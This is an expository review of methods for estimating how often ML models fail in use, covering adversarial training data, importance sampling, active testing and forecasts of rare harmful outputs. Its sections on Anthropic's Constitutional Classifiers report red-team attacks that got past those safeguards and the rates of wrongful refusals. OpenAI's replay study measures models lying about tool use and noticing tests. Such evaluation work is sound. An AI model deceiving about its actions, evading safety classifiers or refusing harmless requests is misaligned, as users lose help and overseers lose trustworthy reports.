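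For the first four rounds, ordinary sentences gave the highest accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written to fool a regularly updated model was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for that model. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but accuracy with ordinary sentences had levelled off early, so buying twice as many would probably not have closed the gap. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model on the same sentences, the adversarial ones still gave the best result, with 16% fewer errors than the ordinary ones. On two test sets unrelated to the ten paragraphs, however, no kind of training data made a noticeable difference.

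The third experiment used a system that was already very reliable by one measure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter for a program that continues stories. The filter had to reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. They trained it on ordinary story excerpts, then replaced about 11% of these with adversarial ones in three stages. They also paid people to look for injuries the filter missed.

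| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, without software help | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, with software help | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Attackers needed twice as long to find a failure, but the ordinary test showed no change in missed injuries. With only two failures, that test could hardly have revealed even a halving of the rate. Attacks written against the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were old and that retraining added few new ones. Attack times also depend on who is attacking, and Ziegler and colleagues themselves constructed more blatant failures than the people they had hired.

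The filter's reliability depends heavily on whether wrongful rejections count as failures. The final filter failed on two of about 100,000 ordinary continuations, a θ of 0.00002, when wrongful rejections are ignored, but θ is about 0.24 when they are counted. Ignoring them made some sense for this product, because the program could write another continuation and readers found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. It would make less sense for a chatbot, which usually has nothing else to offer when it refuses a harmless question.

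Differences in the test sets and the number of rounds explain much of the disagreement. Kaushik and colleagues collected questions in a single round, and training on ordinary text also gave better results after one round of the experiment with ten paragraphs. Their clearest losses came on text from other sources, where Wallace and colleagues found no benefit either. The starting error rate also matters, since a filter that misses only two injuries in 2,447 can improve very little on ordinary text. The share of ordinary text in the training data differed too. Kaushik and colleagues' adversarial training sets contained no ordinary questions, and mixing in the original training data removed some of the disadvantage. Ziegler and colleagues kept nearly nine-tenths of their ordinary excerpts.

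These experiments favour collecting ordinary text before adversarial text when a model still makes many ordinary mistakes. Mitchell gave similar advice on the order of tests for conventional software.

### Refusals and failures in real traffic

By 2026, AI companies were measuring some of these effects in conversations from products in use. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block text that breaks written rules, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training data includes automatically generated attacks and harmless text.

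Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a strict prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for an attack that worked on all ten of their forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, although some attackers extracted part of the information. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it too restrictive to sell.

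A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of a varied set of attacks that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the chatbot without classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. To keep this increase small, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and chose blocking thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible within set limits on wrongful refusals. They also found that classifiers trained on more data, with more variations of each example, generally caught more attacks at the same rate of wrongful refusals.

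An average over all users can hide worse service for some of them. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so a chemist would probably find the product less reliable than it appears from the sample of ordinary conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares an earlier design with three newer ones. The exchange classifier evaluates a reply together with the request that led to it. The two-stage system uses a classifier that needs little computing to select conversations for further checking, and the final system makes that first check using the chatbot's internal signals. The final system uses 3.5% as much computing as the earlier design. In the table, an attack is serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

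| System | Serious attacks found | Red-team queries | Attacks per million queries | User queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 0.050% figure, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of traffic, mostly December 2025, that the final system classified without blocking anything. Some of the flagged queries must have deserved a refusal, so the classifiers' rate of wrongful refusals is lower still. The figure excludes refusals by the chatbot itself and doesn't measure how many harmful answers the classifiers missed.

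The evidence that the final system resists attacks better than the others is weaker than it looks in the table. If its true rate of serious attacks were the same as the two-stage system's, 198,000 queries would still produce at most one serious attack about 48% of the time. Even at the earlier design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The number of attacks found also depends on the attackers. Experts working outside the reward programme found attacks on the two-stage system that worked on all the forbidden questions, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

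Refusals are easier to count, though the rate depends on whose conversations the developers use. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, an almost twofold difference. The system that refused 0.073% is a version of the earlier design, so the new designs can't explain most of the fall from the 0.38 points of 2025 to 0.05%.

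Whether such a filter is worth having depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that one request in a million seeks help with a weapon, that all such requests would succeed without a filter, and that the filter stops 80% of them. A filter that refuses 0.05% of traffic then stops one harmful answer for every 625 refusals. At a refusal rate of 0.38% it takes 4,750 refusals to stop one, and at 44% it takes 550,000. Refusing 625 requests to stop one harmful answer seems easily justified for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but would be absurd for mildly offensive jokes. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and attackers would change their behaviour in response to the filter.

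OpenAI uses old conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release. It removes the old model's reply from a conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and checks the new reply for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI has analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, covering models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 and 20 kinds of behaviour, such as lying about tool use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* checks these forecasts against the rates found after release. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations gave a better forecast than the previous model's rate in eight of 11 comparisons. It also beat forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons. Four is a small number, but the result fits the other evidence that such prompts poorly predict how often a model fails in use.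 The new models also took replayed conversations for tests about as often as they did real ones, which was not true of traditional tests.

Replaying may not reflect real use, because the user's earlier messages were responses to the old model and people may write differently to the new one. It also covers only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it would miss harmful answers as rare as those in the weapons example. Its forecasts concern whole models, and Anthropic's traffic figures concern whole filters, so neither separates the effect of adversarial training data from that of other changes.

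Outside researchers can rarely check such figures because the conversations are private. OpenAI has looked into whether these researchers could replay public WildChat conversations instead. Anthropic's experience with its first two systems suggests that the resulting rates could be fairly inaccurate, even if the method works.

Companies can also look for failures they didn't list in advance. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models to analyze users' responses and identify what went wrong. A user who writes "that's not what I asked" has in effect labelled a failure that occurred in use. Users don't notice every mistake, though, and they won't complain about a harmful answer they wanted.

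### Tests built from earlier failures

Developers can turn known failures into a test for later models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected questions that most people find easy but models sometimes get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each original question had to be simple, a wrong answer had to look absurd, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. They built 544 prompts from the qualifying questions, in groups of four close variants.

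The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Because the selection favours questions that models find hard, the remaining 2% to 4% can't be taken as their failure rate on easy questions in use. Suppose there are 1,000 easy questions, and models fail on 990 of them once in 1,000 tries and on the other ten half the time. If users ask them all equally often, the failure rate in use, θ, is about 0.006. With five models and four tries each, about 20 of the 990 would be selected because of a chance error, along with practically all of the other ten. On the resulting test, similar models would fail about 17% of the time, 28 times as often as in use.

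The score could also be too optimistic for other users, because it covers single questions with answers that are easy to check, while people also give chatbots long and difficult tasks. A test that keeps adding new failures also could not show whether θ is falling over the years. Google launched the exam with a public competition that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If each new edition contained only such tasks, scores could stay the same even while the models became much more reliable for users.

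The exam is more informative about consistency. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right across repeated tries and all variants of a question, the average for the five best models fell to 85.8%. When a single success was enough, each of these models got every group of variants right, so they mostly failed on questions they were able to answer. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Questions that depend on a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions.

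Two models with the same single-try score can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one always fails on the same 3% of questions, and the other has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question. Both have a failure rate θ of 0.03. If someone asks each question four times, the first model will be right every time on 97% of the questions, but the second on only 89%.

This difference affects what a developer should do about the failures. A company that uses either model to read 1,000 forms a day would get about 30 wrong results. With the second model, it could read every form three times and accept the majority answer, which would leave fewer than three errors a day without retraining. Rereading the forms with the first model would give the same 30 wrong answers, so the company would have to find out what those forms have in common.

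## Estimating the failure rate from operational inputs

*Humanity's First Exam* can't be used to estimate the failure rate θ, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had already got wrong. To estimate θ directly, testers need to sample the inputs that users send and have the model's answer to each one checked. Checking is usually the main expense, so most research on the subject is about getting a better estimate from fewer checked answers.

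### Random samples

Suppose a company picks $n$ users' photos at random, has people label them, and finds that its model gets $k$ of them wrong. The estimate of θ and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

$$\hat\theta=\frac{k}{n},\qquad \hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}.$$

The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many such samples would equal θ. With 41 failures in 1,000 photos, the estimate is 0.041 and the interval runs from 0.029 to 0.053. The interval formula is inaccurate when there are few failures. With one failure in 1,000, it gives a lower limit below zero, while an exact calculation gives an interval from 0.000025 to 0.0056. With no failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail.

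A test without failures does still set an upper limit on θ. A model with failure rate θ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-\theta)^n$, and testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. The number of tests they need is therefore

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\theta)}\approx\frac{3}{\theta}.$$

To show that θ is below $10^{-4}$, a company needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, which would take 500 hours at one minute per photo. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 tests. The model has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true failure rate of $10^{-4}$ would pass all 30,000 tests only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of $10^{-5}$ would do so 74% of the time. For the aircraft requirement of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the rule gives three billion hours of testing, or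 about 340,000 years.

The rule assumes that the photos come from the operational profile, that they are independent of each other and that the labels are right. It also applies to only one version of the model, so the count of successful tests goes back to zero after retraining. An image classifier's developers can test the new version on the same labelled photos with little extra work, provided they haven't used those photos for training or for choosing between versions. A chatbot's developers have to check the new version's replies, even if they reuse the same prompts.

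Randomly sampling inputs to a very accurate model also gives developers few failures to repair. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) tested a network that misread fewer than 1% of handwritten digits. They found no failures in 18 of 30 small random samples, so each of those 18 gave an estimated accuracy of 100%.

### Favouring likely failures without biasing the estimate

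Testers can look for failures and still get an unbiased estimate if they know how much more likely they were to select each input than users are to send it. Let $V(x)$ be the probability that a test uses input $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a user sends it. Then

$$\theta=\sum_x Q(x)\,\mathrm{fail}(x)=\sum_x V(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{V(x)}\,\mathrm{fail}(x),$$

so testers who draw inputs from $V$ can estimate θ by

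$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q(x_i)}{V(x_i)}\,\mathrm{fail}(x_i).$$

Statisticians call the ratio $Q/V$ an importance weight. If testers select a photo five times as often as users send it, a failure on it counts as one fifth of a failure. Testers must have some chance of selecting every failing input that users might send, since weighting can't correct for inputs they never try. When testers choose from a collection of $N$ user photos, $Q(x)$ is $1/N$ for each photo, and the formula is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.

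Suppose a company has collected 10,000 photos, of which 1,000 are dim. Its model fails on 5% of the dim photos and 0.1% of the bright ones, so the overall failure rate θ is 0.0059. The company doesn't know these rates but suspects that dim photos are harder. The table shows what 200 tests would give on average with these invented figures. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimate.

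| Share of tests on dim photos | 10% (as in use) | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 1.2 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Weight of a failure on a dim photo | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Weight of a failure on a bright photo | 1 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.0054 | 0.0036 | 0.0066 |

Running half the tests on dim photos finds four times as many failures as random sampling and gives a better estimate. Raising that share to 90% finds even more failures, but the estimate is worse than with random sampling, because a rare failure on a bright photo then counts as nine. If the company found nine failures on dim photos and none on bright ones, it would estimate θ at 0.005. One more failure on a bright photo would raise the estimate to 0.05.

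Stratified sampling avoids much of this risk. The company decides in advance how many photos to take from each group, or stratum, measures each group's failure rate, and averages the rates, weighted by each group's share of use. The best division, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group a number of tests proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. In the example, that means about 87 dim photos and 113 bright ones. Testers don't know the standard deviations beforehand, so they must guess them from something they can observe without labels.

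None of this works with ordinary adversarial examples. An image that PGD has altered isn't among the photos users sent, and nobody knows how likely a user is to send it, so $Q$ is unknown. $V$ is unknown too, because it depends on how many starting photos and random starting points would have led the search to the same image. A thousand successful attacks therefore give no estimate of θ without a separate model of how likely each perturbation is. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) similarly rejects artificial inputs because it aims to measure accuracy on real data.

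An attack could still help choose which real photos to label. A tester could run PGD from every photo in the collection, note how small a change flips the model's answer, and give the most fragile photos a higher chance of selection. People would then label the original versions of the selected photos. If fragility turned out to be a poor guide to failure, the estimate would be less precise but still unbiased, because the tester would know every photo's selection probability.

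### Which inputs to label

The methods for neural networks start with a large collection of unlabelled operational inputs and pick a few dozen to a few hundred for people to label. They choose these inputs using auxiliary information, which is anything testers can compute without knowing the right answer.

The obvious way to stratify inputs is by the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. Li and colleagues divided inputs into three strata by confidence and took 80% of the sample from the least confident fifth. For networks that read handwritten digits, this needed 20% to 38% as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. They then trained networks on data with the labels of two digits swapped, such as 0 and 8. These networks gave wrong labels to the swapped digits with high confidence, and stratifying by confidence needed about three to four times as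 many labels as random sampling. Confidence is therefore least useful when a model doesn't suit its operating conditions, which is when a company most needs the test.

Their own method, cross-entropy sampling, uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, the step just before it chooses a label. It divides each neuron's range of outputs into 20 sections and looks for a sample that fills the sections in the same proportions as the whole collection. The algorithm starts with 30 random inputs. It then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample closest to the collection's proportions. The estimated failure rate is the share of the sample that the model gets wrong.

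Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments on digits, everyday photos and steering angles for a car, some with dimmer light, blocked cameras or lower resolution. Most used between 35 and 180 labels. Cross-entropy sampling needed 38% to 71% as many labels as random sampling, and it saved least on a network that was already almost 99% accurate. With 180 labels on ImageNet, the standard error was a little over two percentage points. But the estimate has no importance weights, so it is reliable only if the sample matches the collection. The algorithm matches them only approximately. It checks each neuron separately, so it can miss unusual combinations.

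Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST so that the same labelled inputs could both estimate the failure rate and supply many failures for retraining. It selects inputs one at a time, about a fifth of them at random. For the rest, it favours inputs that seem likely to fail, such as those the network labels with less than 70% confidence. Importance weights correct the estimate for the inputs' unequal chances of being selected. Because some selections are random, no failure can count for more than five times what it would in a simple random sample.

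They tested five networks with 200 labels and repeated each experiment 30 times. Each cell in the table gives the average number of failures found, then the ratio of the accuracy estimate's squared error to that of random sampling. A ratio below 1 means a better estimate than random sampling gives. The "combined" version of DeepEST uses both confidence and surprise, which measures how unusual the network's internal activity is for a given input.

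| Dataset and true accuracy | Random | Cross-entropy | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.05% | 1.9 / 1 | 2.2 / 1.1 | 44.6 / 1.2 | 11.9 / 0.13 |
| MNIST, 98.68% | 2.8 / 1 | 2.0 / 0.40 | 65.1 / 1.6 | 24.1 / 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.59% | 12.6 / 1 | 13.0 / 1.1 | 85.0 / 7.2 | 24.9 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.66% | 37.9 / 1 | 33.8 / 0.95 | 106.1 / 1.6 | 70.8 / 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.48% | 57.3 / 1 | 55.8 / 1.2 | 131.2 / 3.3 | 108.7 / 1.5 |

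On the two MNIST networks, DeepEST with confidence found nearly half of all the failures by labelling 2% of the pictures. On every network, this version found the most failures but gave a worse estimate than random sampling. The combined version found fewer failures and gave much better estimates on three of the five networks. With only 30 repetitions, differences of less than about twofold may be due to chance. That includes most of the results for cross-entropy sampling, which show little sign of the saving that Li and colleagues reported.

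DeepEST did less well in a larger comparison, *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), which tried eight methods on nine image classifiers and two steering networks, with 50 to 800 labels. With 200 labels and confidence as the guide, DeepEST again found the most failures on MNIST, averaging 80 compared with 15 for random sampling. But it was never among the three most precise methods in 24 comparisons, and neither was cross-entropy sampling. Stratified sampling was among the top three in 22 of them and random sampling in 12. DeepEST was designed for rare failures, however, and the classifiers were only 57% to 95% accurate. The comparison also left out the combined version that had given the best estimates in 2021.

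One of the simplest methods offered the best compromise between finding failures and estimating the failure rate. It selects each input with a probability proportional to its suspicion score and applies the Hansen–Hurwitz formula. On MNIST it found 70 failures with 200 labels, almost as many as DeepEST, and its estimates were about as good as those of random sampling.

Guerriero and colleagues also found in practice the problem that the invented example showed with bright photos. One method first selects a group of inputs according to the group's total suspicion score, then picks an input from it. When the method picked an input that the network had confidently got wrong, that input's large weight sometimes made the whole estimate inaccurate. In three of 27 settings, the method's error was lower with 50 labels than with 800.

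### Newer methods and language models

In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) independently checked these methods on 17 language models that classify code. The three tasks were detecting duplicated functions, maintenance problems that programmers had admitted to in comments, and security flaws. With 200 labels, random sampling had typical errors of 2.5, 3.4 and 3.4 percentage points on these tasks, and several of the older methods did no better.

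Two stratified methods that nobody had tried on neural networks before did better. One, k-center stratification, chooses a few inputs whose suspicion scores are as far apart as possible, forms a group around each, and samples at random within the groups. Using one of the surprise scores, it had errors of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 points. Random sampling would have needed about 310, 370 and 260 labels to match them.

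K-center stratification found no more failures than random sampling, though. DeepEST found up to 88 failures on the duplication task, compared with 41, but its estimates were poor. On the maintenance task, its typical error was about eight points for most suspicion scores. A random sample of fewer than 40 labels would match that error. Asgari and colleagues tested models whose accuracy ranged from 42% to 99%, so these results are weak evidence about very reliable models.

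For large language models, both running the model and checking its answers can be expensive. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheaper model to choose which inputs to label. The cheaper model needs only a few examples in its prompt and no retraining during the test. Testers can choose inputs well without first running the large model on all of them. The method also estimates from a single run how far off its failure rate estimate may be. This helps a company testing a new product, which can't check the estimate against the true failure rate.

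In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to models that write out full answers and found that it did not beat random sampling. The cause was again large importance weights. When the smaller model was sure of an answer, the method seldom selected that question, so a mistake by the larger model on it received a large weight. A better measure of the smaller model's uncertainty didn't solve the problem.

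They replaced the weights with strata. The smaller model answers each question ten times, and the method groups questions by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then takes somewhat more labels from the groups with more disagreement. The adjustment is deliberately mild, so no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as any other, apart from rounding. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a 28% reduction would lower the standard error from 4.8 to 4.1 percentage points. On average, Liu and colleagues needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

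These savings are modest but fairly safe, because a bad guess about which questions are hard can't give one failure an enormous weight. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model tests, warns that adaptive estimates become unstable when a few items have very large weights. It advises researchers to record every selection, because nobody can work out the weights afterwards without that record. Liu and colleagues tested on standard collections of exam-style questions, so a company would have to replace these with its own users' requests to estimate θ.

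### Testing and retraining in a loop

Developers can use the failures from such a sample to retrain the model, then take a new sample to see whether θ has fallen. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) presents a loop in which an automatic checker estimates the network's accuracy from its answers, without labels. DeepEST selects 500 inputs for people to label only if the estimate drops too far, and the developers then retrain the network with them.

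A test of the loop used handwritten digits, with 1,000 new pictures in each cycle. From the fourth cycle on, the correct labels for 2 and 7 were swapped, and the network's accuracy fell from 86% to 70%.

| Cycle | True accuracy | Checker's estimate | DeepEST's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.0% | 82.5% | not used |
| 4 | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
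| 7 | 88.8% | 85.0% | not used |
| 8 | 89.4% | 85.1% | not used |

DeepEST's estimates were within 1.3 points of the true values, and after three rounds of retraining the network was more accurate than before the swap. Each round tested the network on new pictures, so the improvement wasn't limited to failures developers had already found. However, each cycle required labels for 500 pictures, half of its total, and the study didn't compare this with labelling 500 pictures chosen at random, which might have repaired the network just as well.

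The loop also depends on its checker. The successful checker used the fact that each picture came from one of three forms, along with a list of the digits each form allowed, so it flagged an error when the network read a 2 on a form that had no 2s. Another checker used only the network and its training data, and with it the loop never triggered labelling. For five cycles, that checker estimated the accuracy at about 87% when it was really about 70%. A company could guard against this by labelling a small random sample in every cycle, whatever the checker's estimate.

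### Crashes in deliberately dangerous traffic

For a self-driving car, even a well-chosen sample of ordinary driving contains too few crashes to estimate the failure rate well. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of about 1.9 crashes per million miles for average US drivers. Showing that an automated car is at least as safe as a human driver can take hundreds of millions of miles.

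They tested cars in simulated traffic in which the other vehicles sometimes try to cause a crash. Most of the time these vehicles behave as vehicles do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car. This is adversarial testing, but here the testers know both probabilities for every move. The importance weight of a whole drive $x$ is

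$$W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of its sequence of moves in natural traffic and $q(x)$ the probability in the dangerous traffic. Suppose a vehicle would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the test makes it do so half the time. If that is the only change, a crash that follows counts as 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash. If the test changes several moves, their ratios multiply.

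On a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the 400-metre drives in dangerous traffic and about once in six million drives in natural traffic. An unweighted count would therefore have overstated the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. With the weights, the two methods agreed on the rate, types and severity of crashes, within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million drives in natural traffic and 91,000 in dangerous traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

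The saving is smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crashes because crashes with unequal weights carry less information. These figures imply that the estimate needed about 30 crashes in natural traffic and about 290 in dangerous traffic. The dangerous traffic also worked unchanged for a second car model, with a roughly 1,000-fold saving. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles controlled in the same way.

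The estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the model of natural traffic leaves out a dangerous move that real drivers make, or includes it too rarely, the weights will be wrong however many drives the testers run. The dangerous traffic also has to produce every important type of crash often enough. More crashes in testing don't necessarily mean a better estimate. When the researchers trained the dangerous traffic with a more standard method, crashes during training rose sharply, but the resulting tests underestimated the true rate.

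### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Nobody has a simulator that gives the probability of every message a chatbot's users might write. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test to a much larger number of queries. The method uses the fact that a chatbot's answers vary, so a query $x$ that produced a harmless answer in the test may still have a small probability $\pi(x)$ of producing a harmful one. The developer can measure this probability by sampling many answers or by reading it directly from the model.

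Let $t_n$ be the level of risk that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large $n$ these levels follow a straight line on suitable scales:

$$\ln(-\ln t_n)\approx c-d\ln n.$$

The developer fits $c$ and $d$ to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extends the line. The line's shape comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries finds that one query in 100 has a risk above 0.00034 and one in 1,000 has a risk above 0.0025. The values of $-\ln t_n$ are then 8 and 6, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln t_n$ by 0.75. The line predicts that one query in 10,000 will have a risk above 0.011, and one in 100,000 a risk above 0.034.

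Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 of them. When the forecasts used 900 requests to predict the value for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

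The same line gives a forecast of the probability that at least one of $N$ answers is harmful,

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\pi(x_i)\big),$$

which corresponds to $1-R(N)$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. That is far too imprecise to tell whether retraining has halved the failure rate, but it may be enough to show that a behaviour no test has produced will probably appear after release.

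Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other answers that give the same help. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

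Sampling more answers doesn't replace testing more queries. A developer who gets 100 harmless answers to each of 1,000 queries can't treat the 100,000 answers as independent tests when applying the zero-failure rule. If users hit a failure region once in 100,000 queries, a sample of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it, however many times the model answers each one. The forecast would miss the region too, unless the riskiest queries in the test happened to give evidence of it.

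The forecast also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as queries after release. Developers could draw test queries from past conversations or a small trial with users, but attackers change their queries once they learn what works. Jones and colleagues point out that searching for the worst possible prompt instead can miss failures that occur in use. Their largest forecasts covered 500,000 queries, not billions. After release, a developer can keep measuring the riskiest new queries and check whether they still follow the forecast line.

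## Building a reliability estimate from robustness measurements

If small changes to a user's photo don't alter what it shows, its label also applies to thousands of slightly altered copies, and a computer can test the model on all of them without further labelling. Zhao and colleagues use such tests to estimate θ by measuring how often a classifier fails in each small part of the input space and weighting the results by how often users' inputs fall there.

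### Dividing the input space into cells

The model splits the space of possible inputs into $m$ cells that don't overlap. If $p_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell, then

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\lambda_i.$$

To measure $\lambda_i$, testers need to know the right answer throughout the cell, so each cell must be small enough to have only one true label. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that, in common image datasets, any two pictures of different classes differ in at least one pixel value by six or more times the change that robustness tests usually allow.

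Their main example comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. Each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier gives it one of two labels, which could stand for a red or a green traffic light. They estimated a separation of 0.004013 from the closest points with different labels. They chose square cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 62,500 cells.

They get $p_i$ by multiplying a kernel density estimate by the cell's area. They estimate $\lambda_i$ as the share of random points in the cell that the classifier gets wrong. The true label of a cell is the label of the data in it. If the data in a cell have different labels, they set $\lambda_i$ to 1 as a precaution. If a cell has no data, they use the label that the classifier gives most often to random points in the cell.

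Both probabilities are estimates, so each has a variance. If all the errors are independent, the mean and variance of the sum are

$$E[\theta]=\sum_i E[p_i]\,E[\lambda_i]$$

$$V[\theta]=\sum_i\Big(E[\lambda_i]^2V[p_i]+E[p_i]^2V[\lambda_i]+V[p_i]V[\lambda_i]\Big)$$

and the upper limit with 97.5% confidence is $E[\theta]+1.96\sqrt{V[\theta]}$. For example, suppose a cell receives 1% of inputs, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and the classifier fails on 2% of them, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The cell adds 0.0002 to θ, with a standard error of 0.000054.

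The table compares the results with ordinary test error. The middle column gives every tested cell the same weight.

| Dataset | Test error | Average failure rate of cells | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Synthetic, sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

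### Why the estimate and the test error disagree

In the Siemens example, the estimated θ is higher than the plain average because the boundary between the two classes runs through the part of the square where inputs are most common. But even the estimate's upper limit, 0.004899, is less than a third of the test error. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent use. If the test points also represent use, the test error is an unbiased estimate of θ, so the cell model probably misses most of the failures.

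The upper limit is so close to the estimate because the variance covers only sampling errors, not mistakes in the assumptions. The published variance, 0.000004, gives the published limit only if it is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be 0.0088, which is still less than half the test error.

The most likely reason for the missing failures is how empty cells get their labels. Suppose an empty cell contains only red lights, and the classifier calls 97% of them green. The majority vote makes green the true label, so the estimate of $\lambda_i$ is 3% instead of 97%. A classifier that gave every input the same label would have an estimated $\lambda_i$ of zero in every empty cell. If the red-light error happened in cells that receive 1% of inputs, the estimate of θ would be too low by 0.0094, nearly twice the estimate in the Siemens example.

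Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in each cell. That is enough for the vote to give the right label when there are two classes, but not when there are ten. A ten-class classifier could be right 20% of the time, twice as often as by guessing, and give the same wrong label the other 80% of the time. They suggest that people label the cells where the classifier does very badly, but finding those cells already requires some labels.

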